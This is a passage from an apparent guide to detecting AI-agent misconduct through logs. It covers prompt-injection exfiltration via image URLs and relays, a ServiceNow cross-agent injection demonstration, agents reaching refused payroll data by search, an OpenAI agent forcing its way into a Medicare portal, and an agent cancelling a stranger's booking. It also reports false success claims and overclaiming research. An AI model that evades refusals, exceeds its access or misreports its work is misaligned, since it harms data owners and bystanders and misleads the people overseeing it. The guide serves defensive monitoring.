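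A trusted domain can pass data on in two ways. With a redirect, the trusted site sends the browser to another address, and the proxy can log this second request. With a relay, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the trusted site's server fetches the other address, so the proxy logs only the first request. The first address often contains the final one, so Dilys can search for web addresses that have another address inside them. This search will also produce false alarms, because translation sites and image searches legitimately fetch addresses supplied by users. Varonis advises companies to review any approved domain that fetches addresses this way.

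Domain checks are therefore not enough. For its own agents, OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. A separate program, without access to anyone's conversations, browses the web and records the addresses it finds. The agent may load any address on that list automatically. For other addresses, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The reasoning is sound, since an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain data from it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* agrees that attacks have become more complex, but says the problem is not solved. Checking addresses one at a time can also miss data that an attacker hides in the order in which the agent loads several public ones.

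### One image request after a supplier's statement

On 3 September, Ruth's agent opens statement-017 at 09:14:07, as its log showed earlier. It finishes its job and reports to Ruth within the next minute, and her browser in London displays the report. The office proxy, which decrypts web traffic, then logs this request:

```
09:15:06  device=ruth-laptop  host=images.tallowgate.example  type=image
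          address_length=212  bytes_received=43
```

Nobody at the wholesaler has ever contacted this domain. On a normal run, the agent's report contains no images and the only link in its email leads to the company's document store, so even one external image departs from the agent's baseline. The burst check finds nothing because there was only one request.

New domains are common in an office, and Dilys cannot investigate them all. Suppose the proxy log for that day contains 140 domains that nobody had contacted in the past ninety days. Eleven of them are less than thirty days old. She checks those eleven against the log of agent output and finds only one there, which leaves her one domain to investigate.

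There are several harmless explanations for a request like this:

- **A new supplier or a new service.** A new supplier brings its own website, and an old one may change the company that prepares its statements. Dilys can compare the domain with the purchasing team's records and telephone the supplier on a number that did not come from the statement.
- **A tracking image.** Marketing emails often contain an invisible image with a different address for each recipient, so that the sender knows who has opened the message. These images are tiny, and their addresses are often long and random-looking, so they resemble a theft closely.
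- **A link preview.** A chat or email app may fetch every link that anyone posts. In that case, the request usually follows a message containing the link, and the program's name in the log may identify the app.

The domain in this case is nine days old. The supplier behind statement-017 has worked with the wholesaler for years, but it may have started using a new service.

Dilys can test the tracking-image explanation by searching the statement for the address. A sender puts the identifier into a tracking image before sending the document, so an image copied from the statement would have the same address in the report. The statement contains only the domain and the first 52 characters, while the address in the report has another 160 characters at the end. The agent's record shows that the model wrote those characters.

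At 6 bits each, 160 characters can encode 120 bytes, enough for the names and bank details of three suppliers. Dilys tries to decode them as Base64 and gets nothing readable. They may be data in another encoding or a string the model made up, as models sometimes do with web addresses, so she cannot yet say that supplier data has left the company. But an address the agent extended by itself, on a nine-day-old domain named in an outsider's file, is much stronger evidence than a new domain alone. She keeps copies of the statement, the report and the log entry in case somebody changes the originals.

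### Requests from the provider's servers

Dilys could see this request only because Ruth's browser made it from the London office. With a browsing tool, the agent could have opened the same address from Virginia, and the London proxy would have recorded nothing. Radware says web gateways and software on employees' devices cannot detect requests like ShadowLeak's, which start inside OpenAI's own systems. Link previews can also go undetected, since a chat service may fetch the page from its own servers.

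Other records may still exist, and the most useful is the agent's list of tool calls, because it should contain every address the agent opened with its browsing tool. Not every provider gives its customers this list, and some give only part of it. A log may also identify the files an assistant read but leave out the text of its answer, as with Microsoft's Copilot audit fields. Before the company connects its agent to private data, Dilys should find out what each provider records.

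The company's mail log also shows when a hostile email arrived, and its document store's log shows which files the agent read between then and the request. Dilys can use these logs to work out which data might have leaked, but not whether it did. To confirm a leak, she would have to ask the provider, which may have logged the outgoing request on its own network.

Sometimes an agent's output remains available after an attack. In the ReLeak attack that used documents, Copilot saved a file to the company's Microsoft storage, and the file contained the address. Searching agent-created files for links to outside domains could therefore find the address days later, unless somebody had deleted the file. The same search works on saved answers and on emails that agents have sent.

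Providers can also block suspicious requests. OpenAI says that when its software detects that a request would send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. But Dilys should not assume that a setting covers every route. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak from Rovo that got past an organisation's own controls on web search. Radware, which sells a product to protect agents, recommends monitoring what an agent does and comparing it with what the user asked for. That is sensible, since a request to reconcile statements gives the agent no reason to visit an unknown website.

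Dilys can run a harmless test to find out which requests the office proxy doesn't log. She puts an image on a web server that the wholesaler owns, adds the image's address to a test statement, and asks the agent to include the image in its report. She then repeats the test with an ordinary link in a chat message and, if the agent can browse, with a page for it to open. The web server's log shows the network address each request came from. If a request came from the provider or the chat service and is missing from the office proxy's log, a real theft by that route would be missing too.

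## Access beyond the requester's rights

An unfamiliar link matters more if the agent has read something it should not have. An agent should stay within the entitlement of the person it is working for. Dilys can check this without a baseline, by taking the resources the agent used for a request and subtracting the requester's entitlement at that time:

```
excess = resources the agent used for the request
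         − the requester's entitlement at that time
```

On a normal run, an agent accesses only files that the requester is allowed to access, so a single file outside those rights is enough to justify an investigation. The comparison with the requester's rights has to cover actions as well as files, because a requester may be allowed to read a supplier's bank details but not to change them.

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

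The subtraction also doesn't show whether the agent needed the files it opened. Ruth is allowed to read her own holiday records, for example, but the agent doesn't need them to check invoices. To catch unneeded access, Dilys needs a different check that compares the files opened with the request.

### Where the extra access comes from

If an agent uses only Ruth's own login, and every service enforces her limits, it should have no access beyond hers. The problem usually starts when another identity with wider rights becomes involved.

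| Source of the extra access | Example at the wholesaler | Name in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account with wider rights | One account serves every agent in finance and can also open the payroll | The shared account |
| The builder's credentials | Martin builds an agent on his own login and lets his team use it | Martin |
| A search index that ignores permissions | A search tool returns text from files that the searcher cannot open | The search tool's account |
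| A more privileged agent | Ruth's agent passes a question to the payroll department's agent | The payroll agent |
| Credentials found along the way | The agent finds a database password in an old spreadsheet and uses it | The password's owner |

Ruth's name is missing from the last column, so Dilys has to get it from the agent's own record or a shared session identifier. A session that uses more than one login is a good place to start.

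Companies often give agents wide access themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in May, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, a builder can connect an agent to another service with a personal login. Microsoft explains that the agent then uses the builder's credentials whenever a colleague runs it, and warns that this could lead to oversharing. When builders publish such an agent, they see a notice that anyone they share it with can use their credentials (Pentyala, 2025).

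Some builders want an agent to use their own access when it answers other people. On a Microsoft support forum, Duffy (2026) asked how colleagues could get answers from ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT requests, through an agent that used his read-only access. Choosing the builder's credentials for the agent solved his problem. His post does not suggest that anyone saw confidential data, but it shows how a wish for convenience leads to this setting.

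Microsoft advises using the builder's login only for low-risk jobs, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postcode, and the user's login wherever the data is restricted to certain people. According to a Microsoft notice that itelio reproduces, administrators would be able to block the use of builders' logins from 25 August 2026. The block is off by default.

Suppose Ruth asks Martin's agent for the department's salary costs. The payroll system logs the access under Martin's name, and Martin is allowed to read the payroll. If Dilys takes the requester's name from that log, she will compare the access with Martin's rights and find nothing wrong. If she compares it with Ruth's rights instead, she will find that the agent exceeded them.

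### Three files out of 2,400

On Friday 4 September, Ruth asks her agent for the usual weekly check of delivery notes against invoices. The run covers 2,400 files, about four times the normal number, and the volume alert goes off. On Monday, Dilys compares those files with Ruth's entitlement in five steps:

1. **Record the requester.** The session belongs to Ruth, and the agent's record contains her request.
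2. **List everything the agent used.** The document store's log has 2,397 files for the session. The company's search service returned text from three more, which also count because the text entered the model's input.
3. **Find the entitlement at the time of each call.** Dilys takes Monday's permission list and reverses every change that administrators have made since Friday.
4. **Subtract.** All 2,397 files in the document store's log were open to Ruth. The other three are payroll files, which were not.
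5. **Look at the refusals.** The subtraction covers only successful access, so Dilys also searches the session for requests that a service turned down.

The date of the permission list makes a large difference. On Friday, the agent opened 300 old invoices that Ruth could read at the time. Over the weekend, an administrator archived them and closed them to finance staff. Using Monday's list would therefore have given an excess of 303 files and made the three that matter hard to find.

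Dilys needs a log of the changes to reverse them. The log has to cover groups and folders as well as individual files, because Ruth gets most of her access through the finance group. If a system keeps no such log, a daily copy of its permissions is the next best option.

The three payroll files are 0.125% of the run, so neither a percentage limit nor a volume check would have flagged them. The robust score is 30.7 with the files and 30.6 without them. They may still be the most serious part of the run, since they contain every employee's salary and bank details. Dilys now has to search the agent's report and emails for any of that text.

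### What the agent did after a refusal

The fifth step turns up three refusals, one for each payroll file. The last of them came five seconds before the search:

```
10:41:28  requester=ruth.calder  actor=statement-agent  session=9c40
          action=read  object=payroll-july  result=refused
10:41:33  account=search-service  requester_session=9c40
          action=search  query="payroll"  result=3 files
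```

The document store applied Ruth's permissions and denied the agent access. The search service reads every file under its own account to build its index, and nobody had set it to check the searcher's permissions before returning text, so the agent got the denied content through search.

Refusals are common in harmless work. A token may expire halfway through a job, so every call fails until the agent's software renews it. A document may link to a restricted file, or somebody may have moved a folder. The agent's next few actions usually help to distinguish harmless refusals from dangerous behavior. An agent that reports the refusal to Ruth and carries on with the other files has respected the limit, but one that looks for the same content through another service or under another login has not.

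Jon Baker of AttackIQ likewise told IT Brew that defenders should look at what happened before and after an attempted access. Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv was stricter, saying in the same article that a company should stop an agent that even tries to leave its scope, or have somebody decide whether to permit the action. Stopping an agent at every refusal would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. It is better to stop an agent when it is refused and then tries another route to the same content. Here, that rule would have stopped the agent before it received the payroll text.

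Dilys also sees that a minute earlier, the agent had listed the folder above the payroll, and the listing included the three file names. The agent could therefore have got the names there rather than from an outsider's text. She still does not know why an agent checking delivery notes turned to payroll files. It may have been following a prompt injection, or looking for a missing name or account number somewhere it should not have looked.

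### The Medicare statistics portal

Refusals also preceded the best-known case of an agent opening files that were closed to it. The agent was an internal OpenAI model, not an employee's agent, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI had given it a research question about medical spending as part of an evaluation.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026), Prime Minister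 Anthony Albanese said that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and that the agent tried other methods until one worked.

OpenAI's email to the agency that runs the portal described a flaw that let the model send instructions to the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file and read it back. An anonymous visitor was entitled to access only the published statistics, so all of these actions exceeded that access.

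OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The government also said it had found no sign of access to personal data, although its forensic investigation was still under way when Diario TI reported this. These reassurances are more credible because the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process claims and payments.

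The discovery was slow at every stage:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
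| 24 September | The government makes the incident public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The government's own systems had not detected it. Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

If the portal logged the blocked requests, its logs contained a usable warning sign on the morning of the breach. The case does not show how well an alert on refusals would have worked, since a public website refuses automated traffic all day. However, a company may need its records months after a breach. If the portal had deleted its logs after sixty days, they would have been gone three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. Dilys should keep records of refusals and permission changes for at least six months.

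Comparing the files an agent retrieves with the requester's entitlements can miss dangerous behavior. Diario TI reports that the research group Transluce saw an agent retrieve a file from a test server of the same health institute after the main site had blocked the download. The file was public, so the comparison would find no excess access. The only warning signs would be the blocked download and the agent's switch to the test server.

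### A cancelled place in a fitness class

Sometimes a service never checks whose rights apply, so nothing blocks the agent. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked his personal AI assistant to book a fitness class. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Anthropic's Claude. Andrew worked for a company that sells AI products, but this was not an employee's agent.

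The agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the agent's reply that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not.

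A log of that cancellation would presumably have shown a normal, successful request, because the gym's software did not enforce its policy that members may cancel only their own bookings. If Dilys defined an entitlement as whatever the service accepts, she would not count the cancellation as excess access. She therefore has to take entitlements from the company's rules wherever an old system does not enforce them. For example, Ruth's ledger might let any finance login change a supplier's bank details, even though the company reserves that job for two people.

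There is less evidence for this case than for the Medicare breach. It rests mainly on Andrew's own account, and a commenter on Schneier's post was sceptical because the story came from someone with a financial interest in AI. Published versions differ on details, such as whether Andrew ended up third or first. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the incident as an example of an agent reaching its goal by a route the user had not approved, but its notice relies on the ABC report.

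If the account is accurate, no attacker was involved, and Andrew learned of the overreach almost at once because the agent reported it, but that was still too late to help the stranger on the waiting list. A comparison after the event is not enough for actions that nobody can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those involving other people or their services.

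### Permitted files outside the task

The 2,397 files that Ruth was allowed to read also need an explanation. Her request covered one week of deliveries. Dilys sorts the whole run by date and type:

| Files | Number | Within Ruth's rights? | Needed for the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That week's delivery notes and invoices | 588 | Yes | Yes |
| Older delivery notes and invoices | 1,809 | Yes | Not obviously |
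| Payroll files | 3 | No | No |

The 1,809 older files pass the entitlement comparison, yet they account for almost all of the unusual volume. To judge them, Dilys must decide what the request required. She can write down the expected folders, dates and actions for each regular job and look for anything outside them. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, recommends a similar comparison between the original task and the tools an agent used. Microsoft's sign-in service has an alert for agents that reach unfamiliar resources, but a familiar resource can still be unrelated to today's request.

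This check is less exact than the subtraction because a permission list shows whether Ruth may open a file, but nobody has a complete list of the files a task might reasonably need. The agent may have traced a disputed price back through a year of invoices, as a careful analyst would. If so, its record should show a disputed item first and then a search through one supplier's files. In this run, the older files come from all forty suppliers and the agent opened them in alphabetical order, which looks more like copying a folder than tracing a disputed price.

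### The confused deputy

An agent can also exceed someone's rights because another person has tricked it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with authority of its own, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to any part of the company's computers. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The employee isn't entitled to delete firewall logs, so the company can detect the problem by comparing the agent's actions with the employee's rights, as long as it has recorded who made the request.

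Checking for access beyond the requester's rights can miss attacks in which someone else tricks the agent. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker uses text from an untrusted source to make the agent misuse the authority of the person it is working for. If that person has wide access, it may cover everything the attacker wants. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, described in the next section, agents also obeyed people other than their owners.

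Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of research on business software, demonstrated the problem in ServiceNow in 2025. ServiceNow's AI agents can find one another and share work, and by default the platform groups agents that serve the same chat assistant into a team. Costello set up two such agents for an administrator. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

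He then created an ordinary user who could write tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he wrote a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to first copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one. If the agent could not do this alone, it was to find other agents that could.

When the administrator later asked for help with the ticket, the categorising agent followed the instruction and brought in the agent that could change records. The confidential text then appeared in the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

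ServiceNow's agents normally run with the rights of the person who starts the conversation. Here that was the administrator, who could read and change both tickets, so the agent did not exceed the requester's rights. Checking its access against the ordinary user's rights would have revealed the problem, but nothing in the request identified that user as the source of the instruction.

Dilys can catch this kind of theft by comparing who can read the original text with who can read the copy whenever an agent copies something. In Costello's test, the copy had a new reader who could not open the original. The same comparison works for emails, where the new readers are the recipients. It will produce false alarms whenever a manager deliberately shares a restricted file, so it suits confidential material better than routine documents.

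The task check would also have worked, because categorising a ticket does not require copying another one. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour is expected under certain default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed to him that it intended the behaviour, and clarified its documentation. A company can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve agents' changes to records and emails before they are made or sent, and by putting agents with powerful tools in separate teams.

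AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because that November it launched what it calls the industry's first monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025). Costello's account is detailed enough for other researchers to repeat the test, but it describes a demonstration and gives no evidence that criminals have used the method.

### Errors in the permission list

The subtraction is accurate only if it uses the requester's permissions at the time of each access. Suppose Dilys's software copies the permission list every midnight. If Ruth gets access to a new folder at ten in the morning and her agent opens it at eleven, the software raises a false alarm. It also misses a real excess if Ruth loses access to a folder at ten but a faulty service still lets the agent in at eleven. A log of permission changes avoids both errors.

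Services can make the same mistake when they decide whether to let an agent in. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only when it starts, then rely on that result for every later request. An attacker who takes over a component of the agent can exploit the old approval. Surapani and colleagues want services to check each tool call when the agent makes it, which is an old principle in computer security. If a service does not do this, an "allowed" that Dilys sees in its log may reflect permissions from hours or days earlier.

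Excessive access is a harder problem, because the list can be up to date and still too broad. People change jobs and keep their old permissions, and administrators open whole folders to save time. If somebody had mistakenly opened the payroll folder to all finance staff, the excess on Friday would have been zero, even though the agent would have read the same salaries. Dilys can look for excessive access in advance by listing the sensitive folders that each employee can open but has not used for a year. Removing that access makes the subtraction more sensitive and limits what a hijacked agent can reach.

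Temporary access can cause false alarms. When a payroll clerk is ill, Ruth may take over some of the work for a fortnight with the approval of the head of personnel. If that approval is recorded only in an email and not in the permission list, her agent's use of the payroll looks like a breach. Before treating it as misuse, Dilys should ask the owner of the files whether they agreed to the access and whether they meant it to include the agent. Somebody who lets Ruth see thirty payslips may not have expected a program to read all of them. If temporary grants were recorded with start and end dates, the software could handle most of these cases by itself.

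Some companies let an agent exceed its users' rights on purpose. For example, an agent that tells employees how many days of leave they have left may read a personnel database that none of them can open. It exceeds the employee's rights each time it answers, which is harmless as long as it returns only that employee's own figure. Dilys can record this query as an exception, but the exception should not cover the whole database. Otherwise an employee could persuade the agent to list everyone's sick leave without triggering an alert.

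## Reports that contradict the state of the system

After Friday's run, the agent reported to Ruth that it had checked 294 deliveries against their invoices, corrected 12 ledger accounts and emailed Martin the list. On Monday, the ledger showed corrections to only nine accounts. Ruth and Martin use the report to decide what to pay, so a false report can do harm even if the agent never opened a forbidden file. To find out what went wrong, Dilys has to compare each statement in the report with the system of record.

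### What counts as a false success

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on using a model's internal activity to detect false reports, separates false successes from admitted failures by checking whether the agent completed each task and whether it claimed in its final report that it did. A false success is a task the agent didn't complete but claimed it did. If the agent neither completed the task nor claimed to, it has admitted a failure. The report is then honest, and Ruth knows she still has unfinished work.

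Admissions of failure also seem more reliable than claims of success. In one part of *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports made claims the evidence did not support, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The sample is small, but Dilys should probably spend most of her time checking claims of success.

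She should count two similar cases separately. In the first, a tool wrongly returns "success". For example, the old ledger might return "accepted" when it queues a correction, then reject the correction an hour later. The agent's report is wrong, but it matches every response the agent received, so the fault is in the ledger. In the second, the agent's report was true when the agent wrote it, but a colleague later undid the correction.

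Some mismatches involve no error. If the agent made twelve corrections to nine accounts, a report of "12 corrections" would be true even though only nine accounts changed. A copy of the database that updates only at night will also lack that day's changes.

### The claim-by-claim check

A report can be partly true, so judging it as a whole can hide the false part. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made to real software developers and then admitted when challenged. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and many came with genuine work. One agent added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Another passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A third reported that a new version was running well, but it had relied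 on a health check of the old version.

The check therefore has to cover the details of each claim:

1. Break the report into claims. Each one needs an action, an object and, where there is one, an amount, such as "deducted £410 from account-022".
2. Find the matching tool call in the agent's record, along with the reply it received.
3. Query the system of record for its state at the time of the report. Dilys uses her own read-only login, because asking the agent would only produce another report.
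4. Give each claim one of five marks.

| Mark | What the agent's record contains | What the system of record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A matching call | The change, as reported |
| Never attempted | No matching call | No change |
| Failed | A matching call | No change |
| Different | A similar call | A change to another object or by another amount |
| Unknown | Any of these | Nothing that settles the claim |

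Dilys cannot skip the third step, even if the agent's record marks every call "completed". *AgentSWE* warns that that entry does not prove the files ended up in the right state.

For a regular job, she can automate most of the check. The agent attaches a list of account numbers and amounts to each report, and a script compares the list with the ledger.

### Twelve accounts in the report, nine in the ledger

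On Friday, twelve suppliers had invoiced for more goods than they delivered, and the agent had to deduct the difference from what the wholesaler owed each of them. Its report lists twelve different accounts, so a difference in counting cannot explain the mismatch. With the deliveries and the email, Dilys has 14 claims to check:

| Claim | Agent's record | System of record | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
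| Deductions from eight accounts | Eight calls, all accepted | Eight deductions, as reported | Confirmed (8) |
| £95 deducted from account-031 | Call accepted at 12:50 | Deducted at 12:50, reversed by a colleague at 15:20 | Confirmed, later undone |
| £410 deducted from account-022 | Call for £140, accepted | £140 deducted | Different |
| £60 deducted from account-009 | No call | No deduction | Never attempted |
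| £220 deducted from account-015 | Call refused because the account was locked | No deduction | Failed |
| List emailed to Martin | One email sent | Email in the mail log | Confirmed |
| 294 deliveries checked | All 588 documents opened | No record of the comparison | Unknown |

Ten claims are confirmed, three are false and one is unknown. The ledger had ten corrections when the agent wrote its report, and lost one that afternoon. If Dilys had looked only at Monday's balances, she would have blamed the agent for account-031 as well.

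The three false claims have different causes. For account-015, the ledger's refusal was in the model's input when it wrote the report, so the model either overlooked the refusal or left it out. For account-009, the agent never tried to do what it reported. For account-022, the invoice confirms the ledger's figure of £140, so the report is wrong. Martin has the wrong figure in his email and will expect to pay that supplier £270 less than the wholesaler owes.

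Dilys can turn the marks into a rate by dividing the false claims by all the claims she could settle:

```
false-claim rate = false ÷ (confirmed + false) = 3 ÷ 13 = 23%
```

She should report the unknown claims next to this figure, because an agent that makes mostly vague claims could get a very low rate. One run is too little evidence for a trend, but she can repeat the check on earlier Friday reports to find out whether three false claims are unusual for this agent.

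### What a report leaves out

The report does not mention the 1,809 older files or the payroll search, so the claim-by-claim check finds nothing wrong. Dilys also has to list the important actions in the logs and look for each one in the report.

Agents often fail to report gaps in their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on reviewing collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. It counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the report falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Together, these two failures occurred in 59% of incomplete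 runs for Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate of any model, and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the highest, so the problem persists in newer models.

The false claims also hid defects that the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But the study used only five tasks, which the researchers had made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so its percentages probably do not apply to a short, regular job like Ruth's.

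Ruth's agent doesn't list every file it opens, and leaving out such routine detail is harmless. But as a rule, a report should mention every refusal, every skipped item and every use of data outside the request. Friday's report broke this rule by leaving out three refusals and the search that followed them.

### How often agents report false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. The runs came from tau2-bench, a public test in which one program plays a customer who wants, for example, a refund or a different flight, and another compares the final database with the correct result. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. Of the failures, 616 were false successes, 753 were admitted failures and 361 were unclear.

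| Type of customer service | Runs | Failures | False successes, as share of failures | Admitted failures, as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This may have kept false successes rare, since an agent is less likely to end with a false claim if the customer can reply that the phone still doesn't work. But Advani warns that telecom was the only such domain in the test, with 15 false successes, and that it may differ from the other domains in more ways than this.

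These percentages describe only failed runs, and a company usually does not know in advance which runs have failed. False successes were about 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false. A wholesaler that gets a hundred reports of success a week would then get about seven false ones.

The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When it falsely reported success, those steps tended to contain reasons the action should have worked rather than a check of whether it had.

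Advani used a program to sort the failures by the wording of each agent's last message. It counted phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. A human check of 200 runs matched the program's labels in 91.5% of cases. However, the sample left out runs the program had labeled unclear, so the count of 616 is an estimate.

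A second test, AppWorld, avoids this problem. Its agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, such as email and shopping, and some of them write "success" or "fail" to a database at the end. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status, the agent wrote "success". This figure doesn't measure how often current office agents falsely report success, because the models tested were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. It also leaves out agents that stopped without a status and two agent designs that never wrote "fail".

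False claims are also common in real work with newer agents. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This measure is broader than false success because it includes wrong explanations and small errors of detail in tasks the agent had completed.

### Model judges and text classifiers

Checking every report by hand would take too long, so many companies use a second language model as a judge. It reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs, with five different sets of instructions.

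The results use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message and 0.58 when the message was included. The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence that the work was done. Giving them the full task description, including the expected actions, did not raise the best score.

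A much simpler program, a text classifier, did better. It learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words are typical of false successes, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its alarms were false, so a person would still have to check each one.

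The classifier depends heavily on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the score fell to just below 0.7. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one version's score rose to 0.79–0.83. So Dilys would need examples from the wholesaler's own agents, which she could collect by doing the claim-by-claim check for a few months.

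On AppWorld, a similar classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge only 0.54, but this comparison is weak evidence about monitoring. Both were tested only on failed runs. The classifier had to separate false claims of success from admitted failures, which Dilys could do by reading the status the agent wrote. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

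A newer model with better instructions can be a much better judge. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the agent's work. They tested it on 2,356 claims and compared it with the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims:

| Method | False claims found | Alarms that were correct |
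|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim detector | 87% | 91% |
| Plain question | 60% | 79% |

Some of the detector's mistakes came from requiring too much proof. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software had created a file. The installation normally creates that file, but the detector flagged the report because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

These results do not directly contradict Advani's, because the tasks, models and measures were different, but they suggest that the old judges' scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do with a claim-by-claim check. Both kinds of judge read the record of a run and do not query the system of record, so they can miss a correction that the ledger accepted but never saved. Dilys can settle Ruth's twelve deductions with one database query, so she does not need a judge for them. A judge is more useful for the claim she marked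 unknown, because it can search the agent's record for signs that the agent compared the deliveries with the invoices.

### Two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents closely, whereas the studies above measured how often reports are wrong. The agents ran in February 2026 on OpenClaw, the software behind the cancelled gym booking. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands and change its own instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

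The clearest false report came from an agent called Ash. A researcher had emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, and the researcher agreed. Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website, which was the system of record, and found the message still there. Ash had changed only its local copy. The next day, it published a post about the incident that included the line "Nuclear options work", so the false account reached other readers.

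Ash made another false report after a researcher called Alex objected to being named in one of its public posts. Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone". But the current conversation still contained the names, and in a private chat Ash acknowledged knowing Alex. Shapira and colleagues write that Ash's explanation of the difference between its files and the conversation was accurate but looked like evasion. Dilys would also have difficulty telling an accurate explanation from evasion if she had only the agent's statements.

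In another case, the report was true but incomplete. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, the agent started two background programs and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither program had a stopping condition, so a short request left both running indefinitely on the owner's server. Checking the claim would have confirmed only that the setup existed, and finding the problem would have required a list of running programs.

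The agents also obeyed people they should not have. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and another refused to reveal a social security number but then passed on the whole email that contained it. They did refuse some requests, such as one for an agent called Jarvis to change a bank account number in stored emails.

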